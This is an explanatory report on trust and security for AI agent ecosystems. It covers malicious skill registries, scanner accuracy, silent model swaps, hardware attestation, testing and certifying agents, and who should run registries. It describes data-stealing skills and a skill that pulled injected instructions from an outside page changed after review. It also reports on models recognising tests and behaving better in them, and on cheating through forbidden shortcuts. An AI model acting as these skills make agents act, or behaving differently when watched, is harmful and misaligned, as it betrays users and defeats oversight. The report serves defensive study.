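The best-known attack was on ClawHub, the main registry for the agent program OpenClaw. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, report that the security company Koi disclosed it on 1 February 2026. By 5 February, analysts at Antiy CERT had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. The attackers gave the skills names like those of popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings to push them up the rankings. Once installed, the skills stole passwords,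 cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that give access to other systems.

Publishing on ClawHub required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. Even a crude limit of ten skills per new account would have forced the attackers to use at least 119 accounts instead of twelve. They could still have created that many, because no major skill registry ties publishers to verified identities, according to Li and colleagues.

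### What scanners catch

ClawHub and several other registries now scan the skills they list. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a malicious skill that is difficult to detect. The skill is presented as a way to help with connection problems. Its instructions tell the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files, a settings file adds the user's cloud password to the bundle, and a script uploads the bundle to a server. Each step could be part of legitimate troubleshooting, so a scanner can detect the theft only by following the password from one file to the next.

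Wang and colleagues built a scanner, MalSkills, that lists the sensitive operations in all of a skill's files and works out which ones handle the same data. A language model then judges whether the combination fits the skill's stated purpose. The scanner flagged 620 of 150,108 different skills from seven public registries. The researchers read all 620 and confirmed 400 as malicious. About 90 per cent of the 400 stole data. The registries had not yet confirmed the findings when the paper appeared.

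ClawHub, Skills.sh and Skills Directory, which all claim to check skills for security, hosted 262 of the 400 malicious skills. Scanning had therefore not kept all malicious skills out of these registries, although the count doesn't include those that their scanners had already blocked.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners, four of which registries use. The best of those four missed 4.9 per cent of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8 per cent of harmless ones. The best scanner overall, which no registry had adopted, missed 7.0 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent. Results depended heavily on the language model inside the scanner. On one set of real malicious skills, changing the model raised a scanner's combined accuracy score from 0.16 to 0.79 out of 1.

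Many false alarms came from scanners that flagged any use of a password, even by skills that needed one. Others came from harmless uses of keywords such as "ignore". Some scanners detected a malicious instruction but still let it through, because they rated it too minor to block or dismissed it in a later review. Better instructions to the model raised one scanner's score by up to 22.7 percentage points.

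A scanner that misses only 5 per cent of malicious skills can still be hard to use if it raises many false alarms. Suppose 270 of every 100,000 skills are malicious, close to the rate that Wang and colleagues found. The best scanner that registries use would catch about 257 of them and miss 13. It would also flag about 17,750 harmless skills, so only one warning in 70 would be correct. A registry that blocked every flagged skill would reject about a sixth of the harmless ones, and if it only displayed the warnings, users would learn to ignore them.

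This calculation may be too pessimistic, because the harmless skills in a test set can be harder to judge than ordinary ones. MalSkills wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the harmless skills in its own test, but only 0.4 per cent of all skills when Wang and colleagues ran it on the seven registries. Excessive warnings are already a problem on ClawHub, however. Yang and colleagues collected reports on 84,560 skills from SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that ClawHub uses, and it advised against installing 45.8 per cent of them.

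### Why the published rates differ so much

Estimates of the share of bad skills range from one in a thousand to nearly half, mostly because researchers counted different things.

| What counted as bad | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, after a second team rechecked the labels | 98,380 | 0.10% |
| Malicious, according to the original team | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Malicious, confirmed by Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | 0.27% |
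| Takes instructions from an untrusted outside source | 142,836 | 12.5% |
| Has at least one security weakness | 42,447 | 26.1% |
| SkillSpector advises against installing it | 84,560 | 45.8% |

The three highest figures count risky skills, whatever the developer intended. An honest developer can write a careless skill, or one that fetches its instructions from a website somebody else could take over. The three lowest figures count skills designed to harm the user, but even classifying these takes judgement. When Yang and colleagues rechecked 157 skills that an earlier team had called malicious, they agreed on only 95. They judged the rest to be harmless, risky but well meant, or impossible to classify.

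Counts of malicious skills also depend on whether they include copies. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from one collection of malicious skills from real registries, it shrank from 703 to 193. Which count is more useful depends on the question. If a campaign publishes the same malware under 50 names, someone designing a scanner needs to count it as one attack, but a user browsing the registry may come across any of the 50 copies.

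The measured share of malicious skills also depends heavily on the date of the scan. The 1,184 skills in the February campaign would make up about 3 per cent of the 37,858 that Wang and colleagues later collected from ClawHub, and their share in February was probably higher because the registry was probably smaller. In their own scan, Wang and colleagues confirmed 230 malicious skills, or 0.6 per cent. The lower figure alone doesn't show that ClawHub had become safer, since registries remove malware once researchers expose it and the later scan covered only what was still there.

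Between one and six skills in a thousand are probably malicious in quiet periods, and the share is much higher during an attack campaign. If 0.27 per cent are malicious, someone who installs 20 skills at random has about a 5 per cent chance of getting at least one. But users don't choose at random, and attackers work hard to make their skills look popular, so any one user's risk may differ from the average.

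### Malicious skills that passed the checks

The February campaign on ClawHub was a failure of open listing. Anyone could read the malicious files, and a competent review before publication could have stopped most of them. Open listing is harder to blame for two attacks in the summer of 2026.

Throughout July, a malicious skill spread through Skills.sh, which displays the results of three commercial scanners. Li and colleagues, citing Zenity Labs, report that it reached more than 1.7 million installations and stole credentials from software developers' machines. The installation count may be inflated, since the attackers also manipulated rankings. The platforms removed the listings within twelve hours of Zenity Labs raising the alarm, but copies survived in other catalogues. The removal also did not help people who had already installed the skill, because a skill is a folder of files on the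 user's machine and the standard has no way to cancel it remotely.

In June, researchers at Air Security showed that a skill could pass human review and scanning. They submitted one to a community repository, whose maintainers reviewed and accepted it, and every scanner the researchers tried also cleared it. They then advertised the skill on Instagram. Its files contained nothing malicious but directed agents to a documentation page that the researchers controlled. After the review, the researchers added harmful instructions to that page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents.

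A better scanner would not have solved this, because there was nothing to find when the skill was scanned. Li and colleagues suggest tying a user's approval to a fingerprint of the skill's contents, so that any change requires new approval. They concede that this would have failed here too, because the skill's own files never changed. A registry could refuse skills that take instructions from outside pages, but about one skill in eight does so, and those skills have 6.7 million installations in total. Otherwise the protection has to come from containment, such as blocking unfamiliar internet addresses.

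Agent registries are more exposed to this problem than skill registries. A third-party agent runs entirely on its provider's machines, so everything that determines its behaviour is outside the registry's control, like that documentation page. Even the Agent Name Service relies on providers to declare their own changes.

### What a fair comparison would need

Between 2023 and 2024, OpenAI ran a strict registry for ChatGPT plugins, an earlier kind of add-on. Every plugin had to pass automated and human checks before it appeared in the plugin store. Plugins ran on their providers' servers and could perform only the operations they had declared. Few developers or users adopted them, which Li and colleagues attribute to the programming skill that plugins required and the narrow range of things they could do. OpenAI shut the system down in April 2024 and directed developers to newer ways of extending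 ChatGPT. It would be useful to know how many malicious plugins the review rejected, how many it let through and how many honest developers it put off.

Comparing today's registries doesn't show whether security checks work. In the scan by Wang and colleagues, the three registries that claim to run checks had 2.6 confirmed malicious skills per thousand listings, and the other four had 2.2. This suggests that checks don't help, but excluding ClawHub lowers the rate for registries with checks to 0.5 per thousand, which suggests that they help a lot. ClawHub may have had more malware because its scanning was worse, or because attackers preferred a registry that serves OpenClaw's many users. The number of malicious listings is also a poor measure of harm, because one popular skill can reach more victims than a thousand obscure ones. Skills.sh had the lowest rate of the seven, about 0.2 per thousand,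 and then hosted the July campaign.

A fair test would randomly assign new publishers on a single registry to different entry rules. Some would face no checks, some an automated scan, and some a scan, a human review and proof of identity. A separate team that did not know the assignments would examine every skill that got through, along with any outside pages it relied on, and repeat the examination for at least six months. They would count how many malicious skills were listed and how many times those skills were installed. They would also record how many honest publishers each rule delayed or rejected, and how many applicants gave up when asked to identify themselves.

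With the registry's consent, the researchers could also submit harmless imitations of known attacks under each rule, including some that change after approval. This would measure what each rule catches without waiting for real attacks. It would not measure deterrence, the main benefit advocates of registration expect from proof of identity, so the researchers would still need the real submissions. The same design could work for a registry of agents if the researchers could keep sending the listed agents tasks after admission.

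The trial would have to be large. If 2.7 submissions in a thousand are malicious and a strict gate lets through half as many malicious ones as an open gate, researchers would need about 17,400 submissions under each rule to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Even that number assumes submissions are independent, but on ClawHub twelve accounts were behind 1,184 malicious skills. The number of separate attackers matters more than the number of skills, and a single registry might see only a few dozen attackers in a year.

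## Whether a passed test predicts later conduct

A provider can change a third-party agent after it passes a test, much as Air Security's researchers changed what their skill did after it passed review. Suppose the contract-review agent passed all 59 challenge tasks in March, and the company wants to rely on that result in September. The result is a good guide only if the provider still runs the same system, the agent treats real contracts as it treated the test, and the test measured how well it reviews contracts. When several agents share the work, the company also needs to know how their mistakes combine.

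### How often models change without notice

Many agents run on a model that another company serves through an API. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 such services every hour for more than four months, each time requesting a single token and the probabilities of the most likely candidates. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nobody has changed anything, so the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour periods and counted only large, abrupt shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year.

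Outsiders cannot confirm most of these changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about earlier shifts, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Anyone can download all but three of the 37 affected models, so users might expect them to stay the same. OpenAI's 19 services showed no changes.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected changes to models from their text output alone. They looked for prompts to which a model was about equally likely to reply with either of two words. If somebody alters the model even slightly, it usually gives only one of the two. An unaltered model would give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³), but the chance of it doing so on all of five prompts is only about one in a thousand.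 Of 53 services monitored for 23 days, eight changed and stayed changed. A public changelog confirmed one of the eight, in which the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

Eight changes in 23 days works out to about 2.4 per service per year, although these were mostly cheap services, which may change more often. If changes occur at random at a rate of *λ* per year, the probability of at least one change in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*λt*). The table applies this formula to certificates that are valid for different lengths of time.

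| Length of certificate | Chance of a change at 0.86 a year | Chance of a change at 2.4 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7% | 18% |
| 6 months | 35% | 70% |
| 1 year | 58% | 91% |

The table probably overstates how many services change, because some changed several times while most did not change. Many changes are also harmless. But both studies monitored models, and a provider can change an agent's instructions or tools without changing its model.

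Advocates of testing propose that a certificate expire after a short period, such as Mittal's thirty days, or as soon as the provider changes the version. The second rule works only if the provider knows about the change. The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues cites faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, they affected 16 per cent of requests to one model. A certificate that expired only when the provider declared a change would have remained valid throughout.

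### Detecting a swapped model from outside

A dishonest provider might pass the test with a good model and then switch to a cheaper one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for such swaps among unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models in countries where the makers do not offer them. They tested eight models at each of three resellers by comparing answers to a fixed set of questions with the known answer patterns of many models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised.

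The method seems accurate enough for this purpose. On services the researchers set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest services and missed 5 per cent of swaps. But the resellers are a poor guide to ordinary providers, since most of those the researchers identified disclosed nothing about who ran them. Not every mismatch pointed to a cheaper model, since one reseller's "GPT-5 mini" gave answers that looked like those of the larger GPT-5.

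Swapping in a cheaper model hardly matters if it does the client's work equally well, but whether it does depends on the work. The reseller whose "GPT-5 mini" resembled the larger model also sold a "GPT-4o mini" that appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On difficult science questions, the two models score almost the same, 44.6 and 42.9 per cent. On competition mathematics, the real GPT-4o mini scores 14.4 per cent and Qwen 3.3. A client that retested the service only on science would probably not notice the swap, and one that needed mathematics would get much worse answers.

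A model that passes an identity check can still give bad results. At all three resellers, answers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model, though less closely at one. But the resellers' versons got only about 37 per cent of medical exam questions right, compared with 84 per cent for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A client therefore has to check the work as well as the model's identity.

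Model swaps are harder to detect if the provider diverts only some requests to the substitute. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to detect compressed versions of models, which store their numbers less precisely and are cheaper to run. When a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version, a statistical comparison of the texts flagged a swap no more often than it would have by chance.

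*API-TAIL* (2026), a paper published in October by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports better results. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Honest providers use different settings, which tend to make all of a provider's answers more surprising or all of them less so. The method therefore adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the output is, until the batch's scores balance around zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If scores followed a normal distribution, fewer than one in 200 honest answers would score that high, while answers from another model often would. The auditor flags a provider only if the count exceeds what the advertised model produces under a range of legitimate settings.

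With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents in fees, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 7 per cent of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, it detected the swap at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, served by its developer, it detected nothing even with 400 requests.

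The method needs a copy of the advertised model, so outsiders cannot use it on models whose makers keep them private. It also tests the model directly, whereas the client of a review agent sees only finished reviews. The review provider could run the check more easily, and may want to, because a supplier could swap the model without telling it.

### What secure hardware can prove

Hardware attestation replaces statistical detection with a signed record of what is running. The provider loads its software and model into a protected area of the processor, which the operator cannot secretly alter. The hardware signs a hash of the loaded software and model, and the client compares it with the hash of the version the assessor tested. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card, in which a developer describes a model's training and test results, offers no comparable proof that a provider is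 running that model.

The slowdown looks manageable. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia processor with and without the protection. The protection reduced total output by 15 per cent when the processor handled one request at a time, but by less than 3 per cent when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy provider works. Adoption is a bigger obstacle, because the provider has to install suitable hardware and offer the proof. Somebody also has to publish reliable hashes for the model and the software around it, and the client has to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the provider.

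Attestation could show that the system running in September is the one the assessor tested in March, as long as it covers the agent's instructions and tools as well as its model. It does not cover web pages the agent reads while working, so it would not have stopped Air Security's attack. It also does not make the original test any better.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently when it is being tested, even if it has not changed since the test. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and OpenAI reported that the measured rate of test recognition had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily behave better in it, and an experimental run is weak evidence about finished products. But the measured rate could be too low if a model can recognise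 a test without showing it.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in a fraction *p* of ordinary tasks, recognises a fraction *q* of test tasks, and never misbehaves in the ones it recognises. Its failure rate in the test is (1 − *q*) × *p*. If *p* is 5 per cent and the agent recognises one test task in five, it fails 4 per cent of test tasks and has a 9 per cent chance of passing all 59, compared with 5 per cent if it recognised none. If it recognises nine in ten, its chance of passing rises to 74 per cent. Recognition at the level measured in 2025 would weaken such a test only slightly, but much higher rates would make it nearly worthless.

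A provider can produce the same effect even if the agent doesn't recognise the test. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider could identify well-known test questions and send them to the advertised model, while a cheaper one handled ordinary requests. The test result would then be accurate for the advertised model, but clients would rarely get that model.

Advocates of testing respond to both problems by hiding challenge tasks in ordinary work. A company that sends an agent 100 contracts a month could add five it wrote itself, using the same account and format, without revealing which they are. If neither the agent nor its provider can identify the test contracts, the agent has to do well on all the contracts to do well on the tests.

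Hidden tasks also continue after the agent is admitted, so they can reveal a decline. If an update makes the agent fail on one contract in five, five hidden tasks a month have a 67 per cent chance of exposing the problem in the first month and a 96 per cent chance within three. Smaller declines take longer to find. The company would need almost a year to complete another 59 tasks at five a month, while twenty clients that pooled their results could do it in less than three weeks.

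The artificial contracts have to look real, which is difficult if many clients generate them with the same program. A company can instead have its lawyers check a random sample of real contracts, but their time is expensive. Both methods also test only the work that the provider returns, so a provider could return a perfect review every time while secretly selling its clients' contracts to competitors.

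### Scores that depend on the marking

A test can also fail to measure what its name suggests. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

Assessors can score a result obtained by cheating as a success or a failure, but neither is clearly right. A model that gets a good result through a forbidden shortcut has not shown that it can do the task, but counting every such attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task without cheating. For example, someone testing an agent on contract review could accidentally leave the lawyers' own review in a folder that the agent can open. The agent might copy it, and an assessor who read only the finished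 reviews would give it full marks.

The tasks in a test can be faulty. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in a leading coding test were broken. If all the broken tasks rejected correct work, a perfect programmer would score about 70 per cent, and a certificate with a pass mark of 95 per cent would exclude every honest agent. An agent that scored 80 per cent must have gained some marks in another way, perhaps by having seen the expected answers during training.

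Coding should be one of the easier skills to test, because a computer can run the code to check whether it works. Reid and colleagues contrast it with law, where checking an answer requires a qualified practitioner. A test of contract review might therefore contain as many faulty tasks as a coding test, and they would be harder to find.

Advocates of testing can reply that people discovered these problems by examining the tests, and that a provider's bare claim would have given them nothing to examine. A tester can remove broken tasks and publish scores under more than one rule for how to count cheating. A faulty test may also rank agents correctly even when their scores are wrong, since every agent faces the same faults. This last reply is weaker if some agents exploit the faults better than others, because the ranking would then reflect exploitation as well as skill.

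Even an accurate average score doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability (being able to succeed) from reliability (succeeding every time). Suppose an agent reviews 100 contracts once each and gets 90 right. It might always succeed on those 90 and always fail on the other ten, or it might have a 90 per cent chance of success on every contract. If the agent only has to approve or reject each contract, running it three times and taking the majority verdict would raise its accuracy to 97 per cent in the second case but change nothing in the first. A tester can tell the two cases apart only by repeating the same tasks.

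### Three good agents in a row

A client may also want to use several tested agents together. Mittal gives the example of a planning agent that asks agent A to extract the obligations from a contract. A asks B to summarise the clauses, and B asks C to resolve the cross-references. Each agent is right 85 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and any one error spoils the result, the chain is right with probability

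0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.614,

or about 61 per cent. None of the agents reports a problem. With five agents the figure falls to 44 per cent. For a chain of three to be right 95 per cent of the time, each agent would have to be right about 98.3 per cent of the time.

The errors may not be independent. Out of 100 contracts, each agent gets 15 wrong. If all three fail on the same 15, perhaps because those contracts are unusually hard, the chain gets 85 right. If no two agents fail on the same contract, there are 45 failures and the chain gets 55 right. The separate test results therefore put the chain's accuracy between 55 and 85 per cent. Overlap is likely when agents run on the same model or on models with similar training data. If half of each agent's errors are on contracts that all three get wrong, and the rest are independent, the chain is right about 72 per cent of the time.

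Shared errors thus make a chain more reliable than simple multiplication suggests, but they also make checking less useful. If a checker catches half of each agent's errors and somebody corrects them, the error rate at each step falls from 15 to 7.5 per cent and the chain's accuracy rises to 79 per cent (0.925³). But a checker that runs on the same model may miss every error the agent makes, which would leave accuracy unchanged.

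The separate tests also probably gave each agent a clean document, whereas in the chain B works from A's output. If A leaves out an obligation, B might summarise the incomplete list faultlessly, or it might notice that something is missing and ask for it. Testing B alone measures neither behaviour, so 85 per cent may be the wrong figure for B in the chain.

Testing the whole chain avoids these problems, and a company that always uses the same three agents can do it with another 59 tasks. Such testing is impractical in an open market where agents choose their own partners. Ten candidates for each of the three roles make 1,000 possible chains, and testing them all would take 59,000 tasks. Even then, the tests could miss failures that appear only in larger groups, like the smear campaign in Microsoft's network.

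Mittal's answer draws on the end-to-end argument, the network design principle that only the parties at the ends of a connection can make sure the result is correct. Tests and records can help the planning agent choose better partners, but the company still has to judge the finished review. A lawyer who checks it can catch errors from any of the three agents, including errors that arose between them.

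### What a certificate can support

A good test supports a narrow claim about how well a specific version of an agent could do a specific task at a specific time. For example, an assessor could state that in March 2026 version 1.0.0 of the review agent found the planted contradiction in all 59 English supply contracts, so its failure rate on such contracts was probably below 5 per cent. This claim is much more informative than an agent card, and for routine work it may be all the company needs.

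The same test cannot show that the agent can review German leases or resist an attack the assessor never tried. It also cannot show that the provider keeps contracts confidential, will run the same version in September, or would stay honest if a client sent it something worth stealing. Hardware attestation can help confirm the version, and hidden tasks can keep the evidence about competence up to date. For confidentiality and honesty, the company has to rely on other protections, such as sending less information or requiring a bond.

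Researchers could measure how well certificates predict later conduct by following agents after the test. They might recruit 100 agents that passed and 100 that narrowly failed, and record serious errors in real work over the following year. The comparison needs the agents that failed because, if they do just as well as the others, passing that test predicts nothing, however good the certified agents turn out to be. Groups of this size would probably be enough to detect a difference if 10 per cent of agents in one group and 25 per cent in the other made serious errors.

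The researchers would also give every agent two sets of similar tasks, one openly labelled as a test and one hidden in orders from ordinary clients, and assign the tasks to the sets at random. The difference in results would show how much an agent's conduct depends on knowing it is being tested. They would monitor the underlying models to see how much of any decline followed a change of model. They could also put some of the agents into randomly chosen chains and compare the results with predictions based on the agents' separate scores.

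At 20 dollars a review, one round of 59 hidden tasks for all 200 agents would cost 236,000 dollars, which a large marketplace could afford. Getting a fair sample would be harder, because careful providers are probably the most willing to take part. A marketplace could solve this by requiring all listed providers to participate.

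## Who should run registries and certification

A marketplace that can require its providers to take part in a study can also drop them for other reasons, and so can whoever runs a registry or issues certificates. Even gatekeepers that stop many bad agents have power over honest ones, and somebody has to pay for them. Gatekeepers can also fail if attackers break into their systems, an interested party gains control of their decisions, or they make a mistake. Strict gatekeeping for agents is too new for anyone to know how often such failures happen, but the web has had a similar system for about thirty years.

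### How the web polices its certificate authorities

When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to the bank's domain. Dozens of companies and public bodies issue these certificates. The makers of browsers and operating systems decide which authorities to trust, and in general any trusted authority can issue a certificate for any domain. An impostor may therefore get a certificate for the bank's domain from a careless authority, even if the bank chose its own authority carefully.

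In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's domains. That certificate exposed the connections of up to about 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not tell the public. The fraud came to light only in late August, after an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and it was bankrupt within a month. Dutch public services relied on DigiNotar's certificates, so the government asked Microsoft to delay the update that would block them, and Microsoft held it back in the Netherlands for a week.

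Engineers at Google responded by designing public certificate logs. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack proof of logging, so a false certificate either fails in Chrome or appears where the domain's owner can find it. The logs don't stop false certificates from being issued, and they help only if somebody looks at them. The Agent Name Service uses the same kind of log, but each client decides whether to check it.

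The logs work on the web largely because a few browser makers could impose them on everyone. No company is yet in that position with agents, and one that was would also have great power over the authorities. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large authority, after repeated compliance failures. That decision probably protected users, but a company that both enforced the rules and sold its own agents would have a reason to be stricter with competitors.

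### Four kinds of keeper

A state could run a single registry, or control a root registry that approves all the others. Clients would then have one place to check an agent and learn of a revocation. A government can also demand company documents and punish anyone who forges them. Reid and colleagues identify gaps in coordination that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close, although they make no policy recommendations. But any failure of a single registry can affect everyone. An intruder could impersonate any registered agent, a government could refuse to register its critics, and a developer turned away by mistake could not apply anywhere else.

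In a federation, many operators admit agents under common rules and recognise each other's decisions. The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, argues that no single authority can establish or enforce trust across organisations and countries. The safety of a federation depends on which agents each member may vouch for. Suppose it has 100 registries, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a break-in during a year. If every registry can vouch for any agent, the chance that an intruder becomes able to impersonate every agent is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If each registry can vouch only for its own agents, and all registries are the same size, a break-in exposes 1 per cent of agents, and on average 1 per cent are exposed each year. A single registry with the same 1 per cent risk has the same average, but one break-in exposes every agent.

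A federation can expel a member that attackers or fraudsters have taken over, but DigiNotar shows that this is hard once important services depend on that member. A wrongful rejection is easier to fix, because the developer can apply to another registry.

Competing private registries give developers a choice and have a reason to work quickly and cheaply. A break-in at one registry mainly affects its own customers. But if developers pay the fees, registries also have a reason to be lenient. A registry that rejects one applicant in five gives up a fifth of its possible fees, while a competitor that admits everyone keeps them all. Clients could punish the lenient registry by refusing its agents, but only if they can trace enough harm back to it. A registry may also be captured from the start if its owner is a platform that sells agents.

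An open ledger has no registrar to bribe, and no government or competitor can easily delete an agent's entry. But there is also nobody to correct mistakes. If a thief steals the key that controls an entry, the rightful owner may have no way to recover the entry. Clients also need somebody to filter the list, since ERC-8004 has thousands of empty registrations. A popular rating service could then decide in practice which agents get work, and whoever can change the ledger's software would also have power over the ratings.

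Designers can combine these models, as OpenAgenet does by requiring two bodies to approve each registrar. If each body independently has a 1 per cent chance of a break-in, the chance that intruders get into both is one in 10,000. But honest applicants also need both approvals, so if each body independently rejects 5 per cent of them by mistake, nearly 10 per cent fail to get in. Giving the bodies different jobs may work better. For example, a public body could confirm who operates an agent, while competing assessors test it and a public log records what they all did.

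### What honest participants pay

Automated checks that someone controls a domain cost very little. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority funded by sponsorship and donations, has issued free web certificates since 2015. Testing an agent costs much more. A provider that must repeat the 1,180-dollar test of 59 tasks every month pays 14,160 dollars a year. That is about 1.40 dollars per client for a provider with 10,000 clients, and 1,416 dollars per client for one with ten.

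Such a rule could push small developers out even if nobody intended it to. A marketplace could spread the cost across all its members, or let new providers do low-value work with a cheaper certificate. Either option would make entry cheaper for fraudsters too, so new providers must be limited to low-value work until they have given more proof that they can be trusted.

Principals also lose some privacy when their agents ask about revocation at every connection, as the best-protected clients did in the example of the stolen key. Each check shows the registry that two particular agents are about to do business. If a company's planning agent checked an agent for merger law in the morning and one for bank loans in the afternoon, someone at the registry might guess that a takeover was coming. Let's Encrypt shut down its service for such queries in 2025, mainly for privacy reasons, and now publishes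 lists of revoked certificates instead. Clients that download a list reveal much less, but they keep accepting a stolen key until they download the next list.

Public logs can expose plans too, because an agent's registered name may reveal an unannounced product. An intermediary could keep operators' names secret from the public, but not from a dishonest employee or a government that can demand the records.

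### Certificates that limit a platform's right to refuse

Platforms can already exclude other companies' agents without any registry. A travel site might block every automated visitor, including an agent that a customer has authorised to book through her account. Zhang and Xu (2026) point out in *Delegation Rights* that the same block can protect the site against fraud and its business model against competition. They built an economic model to work out whether the platform, the user, or a certification scheme should control this kind of access.

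In the model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest before they bargain over the gains. The provider might spend money adapting its agent to the travel site, for example. The parties then divide the gains by Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join the deal.

For example, suppose adapting the agent costs the provider 25 dollars per user and creates 60 dollars of value. If the platform can refuse access, the agent creates no value until all three parties have joined, so whoever joins last adds the whole 60 dollars. Each party comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 20 dollars. The provider expects to lose 5 dollars per user and doesn't adapt the agent, even though doing so would create 35 dollars more than it costs. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

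If the user has a right to use the agent, only she and the provider have to agree. Each gets 30 dollars, so the provider makes a profit of 5 dollars and goes ahead. Suppose the agent also causes 10 dollars of harm to other people, perhaps by leaking their data, and a safeguard costing 3 dollars would prevent it. The provider doesn't bear the harm, so it skips the safeguard.

Under what Zhang and Xu call certified delegation, a platform may not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but may refuse an uncertified one. If the certificate requires the safeguard, the provider buys it and still makes 2 dollars.

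| Who controls access | Does the provider adapt the agent? | Does it buy the safeguard? | Net benefit to everyone, per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | No | No | 0 dollars |
| User | Yes | No | 25 dollars |
| Certification scheme | Yes | Yes | 32 dollars |

The protection applies only if the user has authorised the agent and can withdraw that permission. The agent must also stay within the user's own rights on the platform, respect limits on its request rate and leave records that others can audit. The scheme gives it no right to collect data in bulk or get around security checks. In Zhang and Xu's model, certification is not always the best option. Platform control is better where the main risks are to identity systems, other people's privacy or the platform's infrastructure, and user control is better where most of the value comes from the user's and the provider's own efforts. Their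 simulations illustrate the model but do not estimate the effects in any real dispute.

A certificate can easily become too expensive. In this example, the provider has only 2 dollars per user left, so it would need 7,080 users to pay for a year of monthly tests. The scheme also moves much of the platform's power to whoever writes the standard. If large platforms dominated the body that writes it, they could require safeguards that only they could afford for their agents, and justify them as safety measures.

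### What public bodies have done

Five public bodies took steps towards identities for agents in 2026, but none of these steps yet requires private companies in general to register their agents.

| Body | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China's standards administration | Released a seven-part standard on connecting agents in June | Guidance, with a plan to make the parts on identity codes mandatory |
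| Estonian government | Decided in June to develop "AI ID codes" | Plan |
| ITU | Announced a focus group on trust and identity in July | Preparation for later standards |
| US intelligence community | Its chief information officer called for a common identity system in August | Proposal, with pilots planned for the autumn |
| NIST, the US standards institute | Published ten design principles in October | Voluntary guidance |

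China's scheme is the most developed. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026) explains that registration providers would verify each agent, give it a unique code and issue its credentials, which they could later suspend or revoke. Agents would have to authenticate each other before interacting. The ministry's summary does not specify whether a thousand running copies of a review agent would share one code or each need their own, which matters if an attacker hijacks only one copy.

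SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, a briefing for European standards bodies, reports that Chinese authorities want to test agents' identity codes in pilots before making them compulsory. Every agent operating in China might then need a code, so the registration providers could control foreign companies' access to the market. A separate Chinese policy document discusses research into registration platforms for agents, according to the website Geopolitechs.

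Estonia wants people and companies to be able to give an agent limited powers. For example, they might let it view data but not change it, or prepare payments only up to a set amount, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). The announcement mentions no law or starting date. A related project, described in *Reason Reserve / Aruait* by RIA, the state's information systems authority, has one million euros to work out by April 2028 how public services should check an agent's authority. RIA says that without a system of their own, public services could come to depend on foreign companies' proprietary ones, which is a reason for public involvement that has little to do with security.

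The ITU is unlikely to become a worldwide root. Its focus group is not allowed to work on AI governance or agent protocols, and it must leave the content of digital identities to national governments. The group can still propose common terms and ways for different systems to recognise each other. Its terms of reference also suggest studying whether X.509, the format of web certificates, could be adapted for agents. ITU (2026) scheduled the group's first meeting for November in Paris.

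The American intelligence official Doug Cossa was concerned with the government's own networks. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity 'on its head'* (2026) reports that he suggested agents may need digital birth certificates. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), he argued that security teams used to give users and devices as little access as possible, but now give agents everything they need to work independently. He wanted to start with a common identity system, and said the government had none covering all its agencies.

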